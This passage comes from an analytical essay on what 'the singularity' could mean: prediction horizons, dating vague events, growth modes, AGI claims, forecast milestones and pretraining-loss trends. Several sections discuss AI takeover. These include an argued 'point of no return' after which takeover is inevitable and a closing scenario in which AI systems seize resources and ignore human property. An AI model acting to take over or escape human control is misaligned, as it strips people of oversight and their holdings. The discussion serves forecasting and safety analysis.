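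This may be true, but it doesn't help with prediction. At the lower of Hutter's estimates, a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Someone working through them by hand at one a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce a single second of thought, and reproducing a second of a superhuman mind's thought would presumably take longer. Sullivan admitted that a detailed understanding might be out of date by the time it came. People might therefore be able to understand events beyond a horizon without being able to foresee them, and the horizon is defined by what they can foresee.

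Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against him, and described a kind of superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the conscious part works with the results. A superhuman might have a conscious part not much deeper than ours and an unconscious part that sifts vast amounts of information. To us it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would still surprise us, since its intuitions would come from information we don't have, but we would understand it better than a goldfish understands a human.

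Bostrom thought people could already use physics and economics to predict some of what a superintelligence would do. He expected it to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable from ordinary economic reasoning.

He also proposed predicting the future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence, since it would be powerful enough to arrange the world according to its own values. Influential people at that time are perhaps likely to hold only a few different values, so the future might follow one of a small number of "tracks", each leading to a world with as much as possible of whatever is valued. He noted that a superintelligence could also want to turn the universe into park benches, though it is hard to see why anyone would build one with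 that goal.

This is the chess argument on a very large scale, and it also depends on knowing the goal. It works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give it others. He also allowed that people might know the machine's goal and still not know what the outcome would be. If the goal were to maximize pleasure, they could hardly work out what the universe would have to look like, or imagine how it would feel to live there.

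Nielsen's predictions are safer because they don't depend on what anybody wants. To him, predicting means judging some possible futures more probable than others. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. By this standard, ruling things out counts as prediction. Superhuman minds very probably can't send a signal faster than light, because such a signal could also be used to send messages into the past. Nielsen also pointed to a problem called Succinct Circuit Value from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. No program can solve it efficiently on an ordinary computer, whoever writes it.

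People also keep discovering new limits that follow from old laws. In 1982 two groups showed, using only physics from the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge had once suggested that superhumans might reach any goal humans could state and measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had found some they could not. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and he remarked that people are bad at this even for their own society.

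A more general objection to predictions about behaviour is that they rest on unsupported assumptions. In July 1998, Hanson accused some members of the Extropians list of refusing to look beyond the singularity, and offered a paper of his own as proof that one could derive predictions from first principles. Dan Clemmensen replied that the paper began with reasonable but unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Bostrom's tracks. But an assumption that might be wrong makes a forecast uncertain, not impossible, and one can make several forecasts from different assumptions and see which fail.

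The belief that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity can end discussion, as Sandberg warned, and make people feel helpless. Bostrom argued that if it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make that world go well, since no action would be a better bet than any other. Yet almost everyone who warns of the singularity or looks forward to it, including Vinge, thinks that some ways of getting there are better than others. This shows that very few people hold the belief, though it doesn't prove that the future is knowable. Vinge told Hanson that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

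### What "after" means at a horizon

In this sense, "after the singularity" means later than the speaker can predict. Like "beyond the horizon", the phrase refers to something different depending on where the speaker stands, in this case in time. Sullivan pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. Everyone alive in 1898 was therefore living beyond the horizon of 1798 and had a later horizon of their own.

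Sullivan thought that Vinge was worried about a worse problem, being unable even to imagine the possibilities. By that standard, the horizon is further away. Franklin, for instance, could not have forecast the 20th century, but Sullivan credits him with thinking of cryonics, the preservation of dead bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later.

It also follows that nobody can be past their own prediction horizon, since it always lies in their future. When Altman says that humanity is "past the event horizon", he could mean that the present is beyond what people could foresee at some earlier time, or beyond what others can follow now. Either could well be true. To check the first, one could take the forecasts that a group made about a question in, say, 2006 and find the year from which they were no better than guesses. That year would be the date of a singularity in this sense,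 but only for that group and that question.

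## The singularity as a threshold or a period

A prediction horizon moves with the observer, but the arrival of superhuman AI or a period of very fast change would not. Both would be ordinary historical events and could happen without anything becoming infinite. It is less clear whether anyone could put a date on them.

### What an event needs to have a date

Templeton's example of the origin of language, from *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, shows why it can be hard to place a singularity at an exact moment. Three million years ago our ancestors almost certainly had no language, and five thousand years ago people were already writing. Language began somewhere in between, but probably not at a single moment, since every child spoke more or less as its parents did. Templeton later added that there had been a few such singularities, and that people living after one may not be sure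 exactly when it happened.

Even with a recording of every sound our ancestors made, we would still have to decide how much grammar turns a set of calls into a language, because the meaning of "language" doesn't settle that. Philosophers call such words vague. One of them, Timothy Williamson, holds that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If he is right, language began at an exact second, but nobody could ever find out which.

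People still date vague events when they need to. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin. The committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It uses measures such as employment and income, and its members use their judgement in doubtful cases. In December 2008, the committee announced that a recession had begun a year earlier, in December 2007.

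No committee sets the date of the singularity, or of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Whether an AI has crossed a threshold can depend on how a test is run as well as which test is chosen. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to explore unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If the threshold for AGI were 90% on this test, Astra would have passed only in the second setup.

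People may also disagree about where to draw the line. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes a prediction that "you and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year" when AGI arrived. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the yes-or-no question with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". The five boundaries between these levels are also vague, so people can still disagree about them, but less depends on each one.

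### Earlier changes in the speed of growth

Robin Hanson has compared the singularity with earlier changes in economic growth. In a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of exponentials, one for each way of life. The table gives the rounded doubling times.

| Way of life | Doubling time | Growth over 70 years |
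|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 0.02% |
| Farming | about 900 years | 5.5% |
| Industry | about 15 years | 25-fold |

A forager or a medieval farmer would have noticed no economic growth in a lifetime. Hanson found that the change to industry was smoother than the change to farming, because industry complemented farming while farming replaced foraging. He took the pattern as weak evidence that another growth mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days.

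Historians disagree by more than two centuries about when Britain began to industrialize. John Nef, who studied coal and heavy industry, found an industrial revolution there between 1540 and 1640. T. S. Ashton's history covers 1760 to 1830. W. W. Rostow looked for a jump in investment from about 5% to more than 10% of national income, and dated Britain's "take-off" to between 1783 and 1802. The dates differ partly because historians use different criteria, but they agree that in Britain 1500 was before the Industrial Revolution and 1900 was after it.

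Nef's starting date and Rostow's are 243 years apart. That is about a quarter of the time a farming economy took to double, but long enough for an industrial economy to double about 16 times. In a faster mode where output doubled every month, even a one-year disagreement about the date of the singularity would mean a roughly 4,000-fold difference in the size of the economy. The phrase "shortly after the singularity" would therefore mean very little without an exact date.

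### Claims that it has already begun

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman based his claim that "the takeoff has started" on what AI could already do. He wrote that AI systems were smarter than people in many ways and made their users much more productive. They also helped researchers develop better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He thought superintelligence was close but did not say it existed, so his criterion was the start of a process rather than the arrival of superhuman AI.

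Altman's description doesn't single out 2025, because pocket calculators and chess programs were also smarter than people in some ways. He also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. Kelly's argument applies to this kind of curve, which has no special point where a takeoff could start.

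Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote on X on 4 January 2026, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he had done more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", and at the end of January he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as the very early stages of it. He gave no criterion for the singularity. Holz's remark suggests one, a large jump in what a programmer can do, but one programmer's experience is weak evidence of a general change.

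VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) uses the pace of discovery as its criterion. It says that for most of history, a landmark mathematical conjecture was settled perhaps once a decade. It reports that in ten days in November 2026, an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and two companies' systems separately proved a well-known 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations. The article concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", though not into a "post-human Singularity", because people still choose the problems and have to make sense of the results.

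This is a better criterion than Musk's, since anyone can count proofs. But mathematics may be unusual, because a computer can check a finished proof. During the same ten days, a physicist working with Astra proposed a quantum theory of gravity that is still disputed. A faster pace in one field doesn't show that science as a whole has crossed a threshold.

*Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* gives a much earlier starting date, arguing that we already live in a "slow rolling singularity". It dates the start to a point of no return, after which efforts to prevent an AI takeover are worth much less because a takeover has become inevitable. It places this point between the mid-2010s, when AI beat the best human players of the board game Go, and the early 2020s, when, it argues, private investment had made further progress almost certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster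 who used the same idea, put the point in the 2020s. One reader preferred a different threshold, the moment when AI no longer needs human researchers to improve itself, and wrote that AI still needs them today.

These claims put the start of the singularity anywhere from about 2015 to November 2026, though the people who make them could agree about every event in those years.

### Defined milestones

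Some forecasters avoid this problem by predicting defined milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, described an Automated Coder in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the group's forecasts for two further milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal from full AGI in an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

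| Milestone | What would count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Even odds by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
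| Minimal AGI | An AI agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Full AGI | AI covers the entire range of human cognition, including new scientific theories | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

Legg had given minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On 25 November 2026, he moved his forecast forward, to a 65% chance before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026), which he calls provisional.

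Top-Expert-Dominating AI is close to what most people mean by superhuman AI, so Lifland and his colleagues are forecasting the singularity in that sense, though they don't use the word. Their percentages express uncertainty about when AI will cross a threshold set at a finite level of ability. They can also assign some probability to dates in the distant future, or to AI never crossing it. A growth model with a finite-time singularity gives a date but doesn't specify how capable AI will be then.

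Readers can easily mistake a spread of probability for a single date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI research might take off during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had only been their most likely year, and that the dates by which they gave it even odds were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives takeoff a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance that takeoff has happened doesn't reach 50% until 2030.

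The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 rests on several methods. They agree fairly well, considering how different they are:

- The group's main model gives even odds by February 2027, once the group keeps only the simulated histories that match recent progress.
- A straight-line projection of AI's judgement about which research to pursue gives July or September 2027.
- A projection of how many research tasks Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
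- A projection of how much faster engineers say AI makes them gives mid-2028.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

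A forecast needs clearer definitions than "the singularity is near" if anyone is to check it afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff they had described for 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

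The milestones are still imprecise. A company might spend months unsure whether it would rather give up its researchers or its AI, and it may never face the choice. Measuring progress towards a milestone can be even harder. The AI Futures Project used to estimate the date of the Automated Coder from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear how long a horizon would be enough, or even whether any finite horizon would be. The measure might therefore have to become infinite, although the milestone itself is an ordinary event. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

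Changing a definition can also change the predicted date, even when the forecast of events stays the same. Legg once described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all tasks that people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objected that this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from a definition the two men had discussed the year before. Legg's separate names for minimal and full AGI largely resolve the objection. By his forecast, two people who both say "AGI" could mean events three to six years apart.

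Demis Hassabis uses the more demanding sense of AGI and still expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to arrive at general relativity. *A Definition of AGI* requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

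### Whether faster progress would show it

A rising growth rate does not imply that anything will become infinite, but it might show that a period of very fast change has begun. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains some unusually good data on this question. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for how well 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, could predict the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

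The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the right words, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always assigned the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

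Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's best model over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that the best model gave to the right word grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

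The lines meet at a corner, like the one in the graph of |x|, and nothing becomes infinite there. Two straight lines fitted to a gentle bend will also meet at a corner, so the fit alone can't show that the change was sudden or that the singularity started in February 2026.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes AI capable. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Someone tracking only loss would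 have thought that little was happening in AI during those years.

The line may have steepened for ordinary reasons. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research. The company also had spare computing power for the models that followed. If this is right, some of the speed-up comes from a backlog, and the line should become less steep when the backlog runs out. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that the sample of code was small and that the figures may not account for a change in how the models divide text into pieces.

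nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a related point about capability scores. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. A person who followed whichever company was ahead could wrongly conclude that the whole field had sped up twice.

Other measures give mixed results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests four of them. One showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five attempts at each coding task and no outside tools. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indices of capability also show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to some models making better use of long outputs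 than others. Better measurements may be hard to get, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its pretraining improved faster in 2026, but they can't show that people are inside the singularity, because that also depends on what happens next. World population growth was accelerating in the 1960s and then slowed. If AI progress does the same, historians may remember 2026 as a good year for AI. They may instead choose February 2026 as the beginning of the singularity if progress keeps accelerating. A very large change, such as the economy doubling in a year, would be easier to recognize because it would soon appear in ordinary statistics.

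### "Money will not matter after the singularity"

In January 2026 Musk said on a podcast that people do not need to save for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it won't matter. A common version of this idea is that money will not matter after the singularity. If "money matters" means that people with more money can get more of what they want, that claim can be true or false depending on which event counts as the singularity.

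Suppose the singularity is the arrival of the first superhuman AI, and a company finishes building one on a Monday. On Tuesday, people still have to pay rent and the company still has to pay for electricity, so money still matters after the singularity. That might change later if AI made everything people want almost free, but in a soft takeoff that could take decades, and houses by the sea would still be scarce.

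Now suppose the singularity is the first year in which world output doubles. If output kept doubling every year and investments kept pace, a person's savings of $10,000 would grow to about $10 million in ten years. A neighbour with no savings, who had lost a job to AI, might have nothing. Food and clothes could be so cheap that both could easily afford them, but money would still decide who got land, computing power or another person's time, so savings could matter more than they do now. The sentence is also hard to combine with this criterion because statisticians use prices to measure output. If nobody paid for anything, they could hardly tell how fast the economy was growing.

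The third possible criterion is the loss of human control. If AI systems took over the world's resources and ignored human property, money would buy nothing. The claim that money won't matter after the singularity would then be true, but not in the way people hope. If the systems respected property, people could lose control of the future and still buy and sell houses, so the claim would be false. And if humans had permanently lost control by the early 2020s, as the writer who described a "slow rolling singularity" believes, then we are already living after the singularity, and money still matters.
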